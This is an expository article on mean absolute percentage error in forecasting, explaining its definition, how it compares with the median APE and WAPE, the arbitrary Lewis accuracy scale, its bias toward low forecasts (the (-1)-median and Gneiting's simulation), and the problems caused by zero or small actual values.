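# Mean absolute percentage error in forecasting: what it measures, where it misleads, and how to report worst cases and horizons

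## What mean absolute percentage error measures

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of a set of forecast errors, each expressed as a percentage of the actual value. For example, if a shop was forecast to sell 110 units in a month and sold 100, the error is 10%. Companies use MAPE to judge demand forecasts, and researchers report it for forecasts of electricity load, intensive-care beds and rainfall. It can be computed in one line of a spreadsheet, but a single average leaves out information about the errors, and dividing by the actual value causes further difficulties.

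### Forecasts, origins and backtests

A forecast here means a single number that predicts a quantity somebody will later observe. The observed number is the actual value, or the actual. The forecast origin is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast, which uses no data from after that date. The horizon is the time between the origin and the period forecast. If a company predicts September's sales from data up to 30 June, the forecast has an origin of 30 June and a horizon of three months.

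Forecasters mostly test their methods on past data, because waiting for new outcomes is slow. In a backtest, they give the method only the data from before some earlier date and compare its forecasts with what followed. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, distinguish two set-ups. With a fixed origin, the method forecasts the whole test period from one date. With a rolling origin, the date moves forward step by step and the method can learn from each new observation. In an example from SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), a forecaster with 48 months of history fits the method to the first 36 and predicts month 37, then fits it to the first 37 and predicts month 38, and so on, ending with twelve one-month-ahead errors. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a careless rolling backtest can leak information from the future,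 since every test month joins the fitting data at the next step. Choosing the method's settings after looking at all 48 months would be one such leak.

Error on the data used to fit a model is different from forecast error, and usually lower. A curve with five adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through five observations at different dates, giving a MAPE of zero on those five, and may still miss the sixth by any amount. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, therefore report in-sample and out-of-sample performance separately, and Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advises against choosing a time-series model by its fit within the sample. Published work does not always follow this practice. *A Study of the Strategic Alliance for EMS Industry* describes MAPE as a measure of accuracy in fitted values, then takes an average of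 5.8% over 20 units as strong confirmation that its model predicts accurately, a conclusion that low error on fitted values cannot support.

### From single errors to a summary

Write $f_i$ for the forecast in case $i$ and $a_i$ for the actual. The absolute error is the distance between them, ignoring direction:

$$\text{AE}_i = |f_i - a_i|$$

The absolute percentage error (APE) divides that distance by the actual:

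$$\text{APE}_i = 100 \times \frac{|f_i - a_i|}{a_i}$$

MAPE is the arithmetic mean of the APEs over all $n$ cases:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{APE}_i$$

The actuals have to be positive, because the APE has no value when the actual is zero.

Suppose that on 30 June a shop forecasts July's sales of five products.

| Product | Forecast | Actual | Absolute error | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
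| A | 1,050 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| B | 450 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| C | 480 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| D | 60 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| E | 40 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Total | | 2,000 | 220 | 160% |

The MAPE is 160% divided by five, or 32%. Four of the five forecasts had errors below 32%. Product E makes up only 1% of units sold but contributes 20 of the 32 percentage points.

The median APE, another common summary of the same errors, is the middle value when the APEs are sorted by size, here 20%. If the forecast for product E had been 200 instead of 40, its APE would have been 900% and the MAPE 192%, but the median would still have been 20%. The median therefore describes a typical error well but is a poor guide to the size of the worst ones.

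Weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up first and divides afterwards:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i |f_i - a_i|}{\sum_i a_i}$$

For the shop this is 220 divided by 2,000, or 11%. The textbook chapter *Error measures* calls the measure wMAPE and points out that it is also an average of the APEs, weighted by the actuals. This is because each absolute error equals the actual times the APE (as a fraction), so the numerator is the sum of each APE times its actual. In the table, product A has half the weight, B a quarter, C a fifth, D 4% and E 1%. The weighted APEs are 2.5, 2.5, 4, 1 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 11%.

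The figures 32%, 20% and 11% all correctly describe the same five forecasts. MAPE gives each product equal weight, while WAPE gives each unit sold equal weight. A warehouse manager who pays for every surplus unit will care more about the 11%. Someone who wants to know whether the method works for products of all sizes will find the list of APEs more useful, along with the 32% and the 20% together. WAPE also requires actuals that can sensibly be added up, so the shop can't pool litres of paint with boxes of screws unless it first converts both to money. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (2025) describes a similar approach in a large manufacturer's planning system, whose scorecard shows the mean and median beside a revenue-weighted MAPE, so that a modest error in a large segment can outrank a large error in a small one.

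The mean and median absolute percentage errors often differ widely in real data. *Forecast accuracy of demand for registered nurses and its determinants* collected the errors of South Korean workforce forecasts over 105 forecast periods. The mean error was 34.8% and the median 20.3%, and individual errors ranged from 0.2% to 191.3%. A reader given only the mean would overestimate the typical error and would not know that some forecasts missed by a factor of almost three.

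### What one published figure averages over

The shop's table has one origin, one horizon and five products, but a published MAPE usually covers far more. If the backtest with 48 months of history forecasts one to six months ahead from each origin and is repeated for 200 products, each product yields 57 errors. The final figure is then the mean of 11,400 APEs across periods, horizons and series.

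Each of these layers of averaging can hide differences in accuracy. Averaging over periods combines calm months with the month in which demand collapsed, and averaging over series combines products that sell steadily with products that hardly sell. The pooled figure also gives more weight to short horizons, where forecasting is normally easier, because the data run out sooner for long ones. Each product has twelve one-month-ahead errors but only seven at six months. A buyer who must order six months ahead therefore learns little from the pooled figure, so *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice* calls for accuracy measures tied to the horizon of the decision.

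The name MAPE also covers two ways of averaging errors across products. The firm can compute a MAPE for each product and then average those, which gives a new product with three test months the same weight as an old one with twelve. Or it can average all the errors together, which gives the new product a quarter of the old one's weight.

*Supply Chain Forecasting* (Weller and Crone, 2012) reports a survey that asked 200 manufacturers for their MAPE at several horizons and levels of detail. For single items, the median answer was 31% at one month ahead and 50% at twelve months. For whole product categories, it was 25% and 35%. These numbers are rough because different firms answered different questions, and Weller and Crone suspect that some respondents gave their accuracy instead of their error, so that a firm with an error of 10% would have written 90%. Even so, the figures suggest that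 a MAPE of 35% at twelve months is about average for product categories but better than usual for single items.

### Why forecasters like it, and how many use it

Mean absolute percentage error is appealing because it expresses errors relative to the scale of the series. An average miss of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30, as *Error measures* notes, so an error in units can't be judged without knowing the scale. Percentages also let a forecaster average over large and small series without the large ones dominating the result, a danger that Armstrong and Collopy (1992) raise in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. And a manager who has never taken a statistics course can understand "we were off by 12% on average".

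Judging by surveys, practitioners adopted percentage errors fairly late. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, collected four surveys. In the earliest, from 1982, 9% of respondents used the absolute percentage error. That share was 52% in a 1995 survey, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007, and in all three the measure was more widely used than either absolute or squared error. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) repeats the three later figures but gives 15% for the earliest. The surveys reached different people, so the drop from 52% to 44% is weak evidence of a decline. Gneiting supposes that the measure suits business because business forecasts concern demand, sales and costs, which are never negative.

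Academic use of MAPE varies by field. Gneiting counted 32 papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, of which 21 used squared error and 8 used absolute percentage error. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared error and 2 used absolute percentage error. Electricity forecasting is closer to business practice. *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (Hopf, Hartstang and Staake, 2023) found MAPE in 77.2% of the studies it sampled.

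More recent surveys of firms are less helpful on this point. *Business forecasting methods* (Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) drew on answers from 370 managers in 2020 and 2021. Among organisations that used systematic methods at least sometimes, more than 90% said they monitored accuracy, but that figure covers monitoring with any measure. The best recent source, the review *Operational Research* (2023), offers a judgement rather than a count. It calls MAPE "very popular in practice" and notes that academics favour a rival that scales errors differently.

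### The Lewis scale

Many papers rate forecasts on a scale that they attribute to a 1982 book by Lewis. On this scale, a MAPE under 10% counts as highly accurate, 10% to 20% as good, 20% to 50% as reasonable, and anything above 50% as inaccurate.

Papers in many fields use Lewis's scale, often taking it second-hand. *Multi-scale Invariant Fields* (2017), a paper on random fields that predicts rainfall, takes it from a later article that cites Lewis. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* credits Lewis for the same bands, and *Regional differences in the utilisation of antenatal care* applies them to Nigerian health services. *Comparative effectiveness analysis of univariate time-series forecasting models for disease mortality rates* uses them as its main standard and sets 20% as the limit for a satisfactory forecast. *A Study of the Strategic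 Alliance for EMS Industry* keeps the cut-offs but changes the labels to a range from "Excellent" to "Poor" and does not credit Lewis. All five papers treat the cut-offs of 10%, 20% and 50% as a convention and do not justify them.

Other papers use different thresholds. *Machine Learning-Assisted Optimisation of the Laser Beam Powder Bed Fusion (PBF-LB) Process* requires less than 5% for an acceptably accurate forecast, while *Forecasting inpatient glycemic control* treats 10% to 15% as the upper limit of what is reasonable. Some papers also apply the labels loosely. The rainfall paper obtained a MAPE of 10.5% from eight values and presented it as a "verified certificate" of high accuracy, although its own version of the scale ranks that result as merely good.

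Even a better-sourced scale would mislead, because the smallest achievable error depends on the series. Consider a product that sells one unit a day on average, to customers who decide independently of one another. Daily sales then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A forecaster who knows the true rate and predicts one unit every day will still miss by 0.74 units on average, a WAPE of 74%. (MAPE is undefined here because on many days nobody buys.) At 100 units a day, a forecaster who knows the true rate will miss by about 8 units on average, or 8%. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* that an error of about 70% is excellent for the slow product and 20% is disappointing for the fast one. A fixed scale would rate the 20% error as the better result.

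Electricity forecasts show the same thing with MAPE itself. Across 421 models from 59 studies, Hopf and colleagues found a mean MAPE of 16%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. After allowing for differences between studies, they estimated that MAPE was 25 points higher for single households or buildings than for a whole power system. They suggest that this is because one household is harder to predict than a million together, and because its consumption is often close to zero, which inflates the percentages. Neither reason reflects the forecaster's skill, but a 25-point difference is enough to move a model from "highly accurate" to "reasonable".

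Managers face this problem when they set targets. Goodwin and colleagues heard of a company that expected an error below 20% on demand whose history looked largely random. SAS's *More on forecasting benchmarks* (2012) argues that an industry benchmark may be trivial for a firm with smooth demand and impossible for one with erratic demand, and proposes comparing each firm with what a naive forecast would achieve on its own data. A naive forecast repeats the last observed value, or the value from the same season last year. If it has a MAPE of 50% on some series, a method that reaches 40% is an improvement, whatever its rating on the scale. If a share price moves by 1.2% on an average day, repeating yesterday's price gives a MAPE of about 1.2%, so a model with a MAPE of 1.3% is less accurate than the naive forecast even though it counts as "highly accurate" on the scale.

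## Why the measure rewards forecasts that are too low

When a manager judges a forecaster by MAPE, the forecaster can often improve the score by lowering every forecast, without learning anything new about demand. This is because the single forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is usually well below the average outcome. The more common explanation is that, for positive quantities, a low forecast can miss by at most 100% while a high one can miss by any amount. That is true, but it only describes individual errors, and it has met a reasonable objection that does not affect the argument from expected error.

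### The 100% limit on low forecasts

If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of zero has an APE of 100%, and a low forecast can't exceed that unless it is negative. Forecasts that are too high have no such limit, so a forecast of 1,000 has an APE of 900%. Any APE above 100%, including the 191.3% among the South Korean nursing forecasts, must therefore come from a forecast that was too high. Forecasting zero every time gives a MAPE of exactly 100%, which is better than the score of a method with a MAPE of 120%.

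*Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* gives this limit as an example of the heavier penalty that MAPE puts on forecasts above the actual. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, traces the complaint to Armstrong in 1985 and repeats an example that Makridakis used in 1993. A forecast of 100 against an actual of 150 has an APE of 33%, while a forecast of 150 against an actual of 100 has an APE of 50%, although both miss by 50 units. The direction is easy to get wrong, and Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Koehler stated it backwards. Forecasters define the error as actual minus forecast, so a forecast that is too high has a negative error. Hyndman suspects that he and Koehler had the opposite sign in mind.

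Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, object to the complaint. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 both have an APE of 10%. Makridakis's example changes the actual as well as the direction of the miss, and the whole difference between 33% and 50% comes from the new denominator. The 100% limit is no discount for low forecasts either, since a forecast of sales can't be 150 units below an actual of 100 and there is no such error to score. (The "symmetric" MAPE, which Makridakis proposed as a remedy, does score 110 and 90 differently.)

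For a known actual, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount have the same absolute percentage error (APE). But a forecast of twice the actual has an APE of 100%, while a forecast of half the actual has an APE of 50%, even though both are off by a factor of two. More importantly, the forecaster has to commit to a number before the actual is known. If the forecast is 100, an actual of 150 gives an APE of 33% and an actual of 50 gives 100%. Sales that come in 50 units below the forecast therefore add three times as much to the score as sales that come in 50 units above it.

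### Choosing one number for an uncertain outcome

Suppose next month's sales will be either 50 or 150, with equal chances. A forecast of 100 is right on average, but its APE is 100% if sales are 50 and 33% if they are 150, so its expected APE is 67%. A forecast of 50 has an APE of zero if sales are 50 and 67% if they are 150, so its expected APE is 33%. A forecast of 150 has an expected APE of 100%. Someone who knows the odds and wants a low MAPE will therefore forecast 50.

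*Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (Kolassa and Martin, 2011) shows the same effect with a fair die. Each roll stands for one period's demand, and the average roll is 3.5. According to SAS's account of the article, always forecasting 2 gives the lowest MAPE, and even forecasting 1 or 3 gives a lower MAPE than forecasting 3.5. The expected errors over the six possible rolls are as follows.

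| Forecast for every roll | Average forecast minus actual | Expected APE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 59% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 52% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 61% |
| 3.5 | 0 | 71% |
| 4 | +0.5 | 81% |
| 6 | +2.5 | 145% |

For rolls of a die, always forecasting 1, the lowest possible roll, gives a mean absolute percentage error 12 percentage points lower than forecasting the true average. The rolls have no skew, since 1 and 6 are equally likely and equally far from the middle. An answer on Cross Validated, a question-and-answer site for statisticians, attributes the bias here to the large spread of the rolls relative to their average.

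### The forecast that minimises expected APE

The general result needs a little calculus. Write $x$ for the forecast, $y$ for a possible outcome and $p(y)$ for the probability density of the outcomes, all of them positive. As a fraction, the expected APE is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{|x-y|}{y}\,p(y)\,dy$$

Raising $x$ slightly increases the error for every outcome below $x$ and reduces it for every outcome above $x$, in both cases at a rate of $1/y$. The expected error is lowest where the two effects cancel:

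$$\int_0^x \frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy = \int_x^\infty \frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The best forecast is the median of the distribution you get by multiplying the density by $1/y$ and rescaling it to add up to one. Gneiting calls this the (-1)-median, after the power of $y$ in the weight. For the die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The weight for a roll of 1 is less than half of that total, but the weights for 1 and 2 add up to 1.5, which is more than half, so the (-1)-median is 2.

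Gneiting derives the rule from a more general theorem. Multiplying a penalty by a weight that depends only on the outcome changes the best forecast in the same way as multiplying the outcome's density by that weight. APE is the absolute error with a weight of $1/y$. Since the median minimises expected absolute error, the median of the reweighted density minimises expected APE.

Because $1/y$ falls as $y$ rises, the reweighting moves probability towards low outcomes, so the (-1)-median is never above the ordinary median. It can be above the mean if the distribution has a long tail of low outcomes. Sales and costs more often have a long tail of high outcomes. The mean is then above the median, and the (-1)-median is below both.

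The lognormal distribution is a common model for such quantities. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm, $u = \ln y$, follows a normal distribution, here with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Multiplying the density by $1/y$ is the same as multiplying it by $e^{-u}$, which changes the exponent of the normal curve to

$$-\frac{(u-m)^2}{2v} - u = -\frac{\left(u-(m-v)\right)^2}{2v} + \text{constant}$$

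The result is another normal curve with the same variance and a mean of $m-v$. The (-1)-median is therefore $e^{m-v}$, compared with a median of $e^m$ and a mean of $e^{m+v/2}$. West (2021), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, points out that $e^{m-v}$ is also the mode, or most likely value, of the lognormal.

With a median of 1 and a log-variance of 0.5, the three forecasts compare as follows.

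| Forecast | Value | Share of outcomes above it | Expected APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.28 | 36% | 90% |
| Median | 1.00 | 50% | 67% |
| (-1)-median | 0.61 | 76% | 52% |

All three rows assume the same perfect knowledge of the distribution. A forecaster who switches from the mean to the (-1)-median lowers the expected MAPE from 90% to 52% with a forecast less than half as large. Demand will exceed that forecast about three times in four, and over many periods total demand will be more than twice the total forecast. Squaring the percentage errors before averaging them would lower the best forecast further, to 0.47 in this example, by a formula that Gneiting credits to Park and Stefanski.

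The size of the bias depends on how uncertain the outcome is. In the lognormal case, the ratio of the (-1)-median to the mean is $e^{-3v/2}$, where $v$ is the log-variance. One of West's examples has a log-variance of 0.04, or typical deviations of about 20%, and its (-1)-median of 6.73 is 6% below its mean of 7.14. A second has a log-variance of 0.09 and a gap of 13%, and in the table above the gap is 53%. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots a still more volatile lognormal series with a mean of about 4.5, a median of about 2.5 and a MAPE-optimal forecast of about 1. The effect may be negligible for a firm with steady demand, but a firm that launches new products could end up with a forecast less than half the mean.

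Forecasts that minimise expected APE also don't add up across series. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) takes two series, which could be sales at two shops, and gives both the same gamma distribution, another skewed distribution for positive quantities. Each has a mean of 2, a median of 1.678 and a MAPE-optimal forecast of 0.693, so the two forecasts add up to 1.386. If the shops' sales are uncorrelated, the MAPE-optimal forecast for their total is 2.674, almost twice as much. With a correlation of about 0.78 it is 1.667, and with a correlation of about −0.66 it is 3.556. The mean of the total is 4 in every case. A company that orders centrally but plans shop by shop usually wants the shop forecasts to sum to the company forecast, but they won't if each forecast has the lowest possible MAPE.

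### Gneiting's statistician, optimist and pessimist

Gneiting ran a simulation to show how far a measure can reverse the ranking of good and bad forecasters. The forecasters predict a volatile daily asset value, $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and a variance that changes daily. Each day's variance is 0.05 plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance plus 0.2 times the previous day's asset value. Large values therefore tend to follow large values, and the long-run average value is 1.

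The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts the true mean for the day, which equals that variance. The optimist forecasts 5 every day and the pessimist 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 daily forecasts from each with four measures, including the relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast instead of the actual value. He then added a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who knows the process and which measure will apply. The APE column gives errors as multiples of the actual value, so 1.00 means 100%.

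| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | APE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who ignores the data, wins narrowly on absolute error and by a factor of 18 on APE. The optimist wins on relative error, because dividing by the forecast favours large forecasts.

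The APE figures are so large because the expected APE is infinite for any positive forecast. The asset value is the square of a normal variable, and squaring a number close to zero brings it much closer. On a day with a variance of 1, the chance of an actual below one ten-thousandth is about 0.8%, and the chance of one below one millionth is about 0.08%. An actual that is a hundred times smaller is only ten times rarer, but it produces an APE a hundred times larger. Its contribution to the average is therefore ten times as large, and this growth continues without limit as actuals get closer to zero. In terms of the derivation above, $p(y)/y$ has an infinite total, so no rescaling can make it total one, and the (-1)-median does not exist.

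The figure of 258,000 therefore depends on the smallest values that happened to occur in that run, and a longer run would tend to give a larger one. The order of the forecasters, however, follows from how the APE is calculated. When the actual is tiny, the APE is almost exactly the forecast divided by the actual, so the scores become nearly proportional to the forecasts. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so the optimist's score is nearly 100 times as large. Mr. Bayes exploits this by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day, which gives an error of 100%, the best score in the column.

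West describes the same breakdown in models that forecasters use in practice, not just in extreme cases like an asset value that can fall to a millionth of its average. It occurs when the logarithm of the outcome follows a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. He mentions cutting the distribution off at finite limits as one fix.

### Announcing the measure or the target

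The statistician lost narrowly on absolute error for a simpler reason. The median minimises absolute error, but the statistician reported the mean because nobody had asked for anything else. On any given day in this process, the median is 0.455 times the mean. Mr. Bayes had the same information but reported the median, and his absolute error score was 0.86.

Gneiting thinks that an organisation normally asks for "a forecast", forecasters report whatever they take that to mean, and somebody later picks a measure and ranks them. He argues that the ranking then means little, and that the organisation must either announce the scoring function or name a target beforehand. The scoring function is the rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and if forecasters know it, they can work out the best number to report. If the organisation instead names a target, such as the mean or the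 median of the forecaster's distribution, it must use a scoring function that is consistent for that target. This means that reporting the target gives the lowest expected penalty, whatever distribution the forecaster believes in.

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. WAPE, as a rescaled absolute error, goes with the median too. APE is consistent for the (-1)-median, which hardly anybody would ask for by name. Expressing errors relative to the size of the quantity doesn't have to cause this bias. Gneiting lists a scoring function that depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast,

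$$\frac{y}{x} - \ln\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

and the mean minimises its expected value. It is harder to explain to a sales director than a percentage.

Kolassa makes the same argument to forecasters in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on M4, a large forecasting competition. A single-number forecast summarises a distribution of possible outcomes, even if the forecaster hasn't written that distribution down, and each measure is lowest for a different summary. This is a problem for competitions that score one set of forecasts with several measures. Gneiting wants organisers to disclose the measures in advance and, if the measures have different targets, to accept a separate forecast for each. He also qualifies the common advice to report several accuracy measures, saying that they should all be consistent for the same target.

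*Forecasting and loss functions* takes the opposite view. It considers a related demand, that forecasters fit a model with the measure later used to judge it, and calls this impractical because any one forecast has many uses. A sales forecast may go to the warehouse, the finance department and the factory, which may need different summaries of the same distribution. These differing needs make it hard to choose a single number, but they don't make the (-1)-median a good compromise. Gneiting's first choice is to publish the whole distribution, so that each user can take the summary that suits their decision.

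### Choosing models and rewarding forecasters

Most forecasters never calculate a (-1)-median, but the bias can still affect their forecasts when they use MAPE to choose between models fitted in some other way. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) warns that choosing the best performer on a measure imposes that measure's properties on the forecasts. Of two models that use equally good information, the one whose forecasts are too low will tend to have the lower MAPE. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2021) concludes that selection by MAPE systematically favours methods that predict too low, and adds that practitioners are generally unaware of this.

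Software engineers have met the same problem with the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), which is MAPE without the multiplication by 100. They have often used it to compare models that predict how much effort a project will take. *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE* (Foss, Stensrud and colleagues, 2003) tested this practice by simulation, where researchers can know in advance which model is best. It found that MMRE does not always select the best model, and said that this casts some doubt on earlier comparisons. The 2002 working paper of the same title was much harsher. It said that MMRE does not select the best model, called the conclusions of the previous 15 to 25 years unreliable, and strongly recommended against using MMRE to compare models.

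The lognormal example shows how such a comparison can go wrong. If project effort is lognormally distributed and a correct model always predicts the median, the model's expected MMRE is 0.67. A copy that multiplies every prediction by 0.61 has an expected MMRE of 0.52, so a reviewer who goes by MMRE will pick the copy, and about three in four projects will then overrun their estimates. The published wording is still the more defensible of the two, because MMRE can correctly favor a model with better information when the competing models' predictions are targeted at roughly the same level.

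Some empirical work finds that the choice of measure matters little. In a large-scale study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* ranked forecasting methods with the measures most common in research and practice, and found only small discrepancies between the rankings. *Forecasting and loss functions* likewise found little evidence that matching the measures would change how methods compare. If the methods all forecast the middle of the distribution, a shared bias in the measure need not change their order, which may explain these results. The results are less reassuring when one method's forecasts are systematically low, or when somebody adjusts the forecasts to improve the score.

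Forecasters have a motive to forecast too low if their pay depends on the score. McKenzie (2011), in *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting*, gives a simple theoretical model of forecasters who lower their predictions because their loss depends on the APE. SAS says that a company that pays forecasters to minimise MAPE will have chronic stock shortages and poor customer service if the forecasters work out that low forecasts score better. Both sources argue from incentives and do not measure how often forecasters behave this way. Gneiting warns that APE "tends to support severe underforecasts" and thinks businesses should reconsider using it.

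### When a low forecast is the right one

A forecast of 0.61 is the best choice for someone whose loss is proportional to the APE. West treats forecasting as a decision in which the forecaster states the loss and reports the number with the lowest expected loss. He regards APE as a key loss in commercial work. Suppose a client cuts a consultant's fee in proportion to the percentage error. If the consultant believes the lognormal distribution above, reporting 0.61 minimizes the expected cut. Hyndman similarly says that whether symmetry matters depends entirely on the problem.

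The client's loss may well differ from percentage error. For example, a warehouse that pays for every surplus box has costs that depend on the number of units. If a surplus unit and a missing unit cost the same, the best amount to stock is the median of demand. If the costs differ, it is another quantile, meaning a level that demand stays below with a given probability. In the lognormal example, 0.61 is the 24% quantile, which would suit a business that loses about three times as much on a surplus unit as on a missing one, as a fishmonger might, but not a hospital ordering blood.

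Rostami-Tabar therefore advises forecasters to start with the decision, work out which summary of the distribution it needs, and only then choose a measure. For those who have to report MAPE, Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, recommends also reporting the bias, which is the average error with its sign. In the die example, the forecaster who always predicts 2 would report a MAPE of 52% and an average shortfall of 1.5 per roll, while the one who always predicts 3.5 would report a MAPE of 71% and no average shortfall.

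## Zeros and small counts

A month with no sales of a product has no APE, because the formula would divide by zero. If the forecast was one unit, the ratio is infinite. If the forecast was zero, and so exactly right, the ratio is zero over zero, which is undefined. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports infinite and undefined values for several measures on data that include monthly lubricant sales and monthly returns on Disney shares, and notes that such series are not unusual.

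Zeros become more common as companies forecast in finer detail. A supermarket chain may sell thousands of jars of a sauce every month, but a single shop that sells one jar a day on average will sell none on 37% of days. *Forecasting few is different*, from Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software to retailers, gives this figure for sea cucumbers. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, argues that MAPE's long-standing defects do more harm now because of how forecasting is changing.

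### What people do with a zero

Software packages handle zeros in different ways. EvalML, a machine-learning library, stops with an error if any input is zero. Many commercial packages drop the periods with no demand and report a MAPE for the rest, according to *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013). Researchers do this too, as in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020). Others put a small number in the denominator. In IBF's practitioner column *Answers to Your Forecasting Questions*, a planner at a parts distributor said their planning group used 0.1 by default and was unhappy with the results.

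A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a spare part sells 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 units over five months, and the forecasts for the last four months were 1, 3, 3 and 4. The APEs for those four months are 0%, 50%, 25% and 20%. The table gives the MAPE for three possible forecasts of the first month, which had no sales.

| Treatment of the zero month | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 1 | Forecast of 10 |
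|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Always score it as 100% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Add 1 to every forecast and actual | 14% | 34% | 214% |
| Divide its error by 0.1 | 19% | 219% | 2,019% |
| Divide its error by $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 19% | $9 \times 10^{16}$% | $9 \times 10^{17}$% |
| WAPE, for comparison | 25% | 33% | 108% |

If a month with no demand is dropped, its forecast doesn't affect the score, so a planner who ordered ten parts that nobody wanted gets the same score as one who ordered none. An answer on Cross Validated makes this objection with forecasts of 100 and 1,000. Scoring every month with no demand as a 100% error has the same defect. Blue Yonder's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty* notes that when nothing sells, a forecast of 1.7 is clearly less harmful than one of 17,000.

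Adding a constant distinguishes good forecasts of the zero month from bad ones, but it also changes the errors for all the other months. The 25% error on four units becomes 20%. The result also depends on the unit of measurement, since adding one box is different from adding one item. Hewamalage and colleagues object to a related fix, a minimum value for the denominator, for the same reason. A minimum that suits a series running up to 1,000 can't suit one that stays between 0 and 1. They add that the resulting score no longer corresponds to a known summary of the outcomes, such as the mean or median.

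With a substitute of 0.1, the score mostly reflects the substitute. If the planner had chosen 0.01, the middle figure of 219% would have been 2,019%. The last substitute in the table is the one used by *mean_absolute_percentage_error* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Its documentation gives an example with four cases, where a forecast of 0.1 for an actual of zero raises the average to about 113 trillion, on a scale where 1 means 100%. The other three cases average 11%. Readers can tell that 113 trillion does not measure accuracy, but the 24% from dropping the month looks normal and could mislead them.

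Another option is to combine periods until the zeros disappear. IBF advised a different reader to use quarterly data if zeros last for one or two months, and half-yearly data if they last for three to five. Quarterly data give a valid MAPE for quarterly forecasts, which is useful to a buyer who orders once a quarter. But that MAPE is a poor guide to the accuracy of the monthly forecasts, because a forecast that is too high in one month can offset one that is too low in another.

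WAPE avoids most of this difficulty because its denominator is the sum of the actuals, so it is undefined only if every actual is zero. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this happens when the test period is short and sales are rare. The "symmetric" MAPE helps less, since it gives an error of 200% for every zero actual unless the forecast is also zero.

### The error that no skill can remove

Small counts cause trouble even when none of them is zero. If customers decide independently and buy one unit each, sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean $m$ and whose standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{m}$. When $m$ is large, the distribution is close to a normal curve, and the average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations. The actual in the denominator is then seldom far from $m$, so a forecaster who knows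 the true mean and forecasts it every time will have

$$\text{MAPE} \approx 100 \times \frac{0.80\sqrt{m}}{m} = 100 \times \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{m}}$$

This formula gives a noise floor of 8% at a mean of 100 and 16% at a mean of 25, so halving the floor takes four times the count. The length of the period makes no difference. In Blue Yonder's example, five pretzels a day and five wedding cakes a quarter have the same floor. The formula is a little too low for smaller means because low actuals inflate the percentages. The exact figure at a mean of 25 is about 17%, and at a mean of 10 Blue Yonder's simulation gave 31%, compared with 25% from the formula.

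Most real demand varies more than this. Tichy and colleagues report that at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, customers buy 87.5% of items singly and 9.8% in pairs, and the multiple purchases raise the variance somewhat. Bathroom tiles are an extreme case, since a shop may sell none for weeks and then enough for a whole room. The average rate also changes for reasons no forecaster fully knows, and the percentage error this causes doesn't shrink as counts grow. When Blue Yonder added a moderate amount of such variation to its simulation, the MAPE of the true mean at 100 units a day rose from 8% to 49%.

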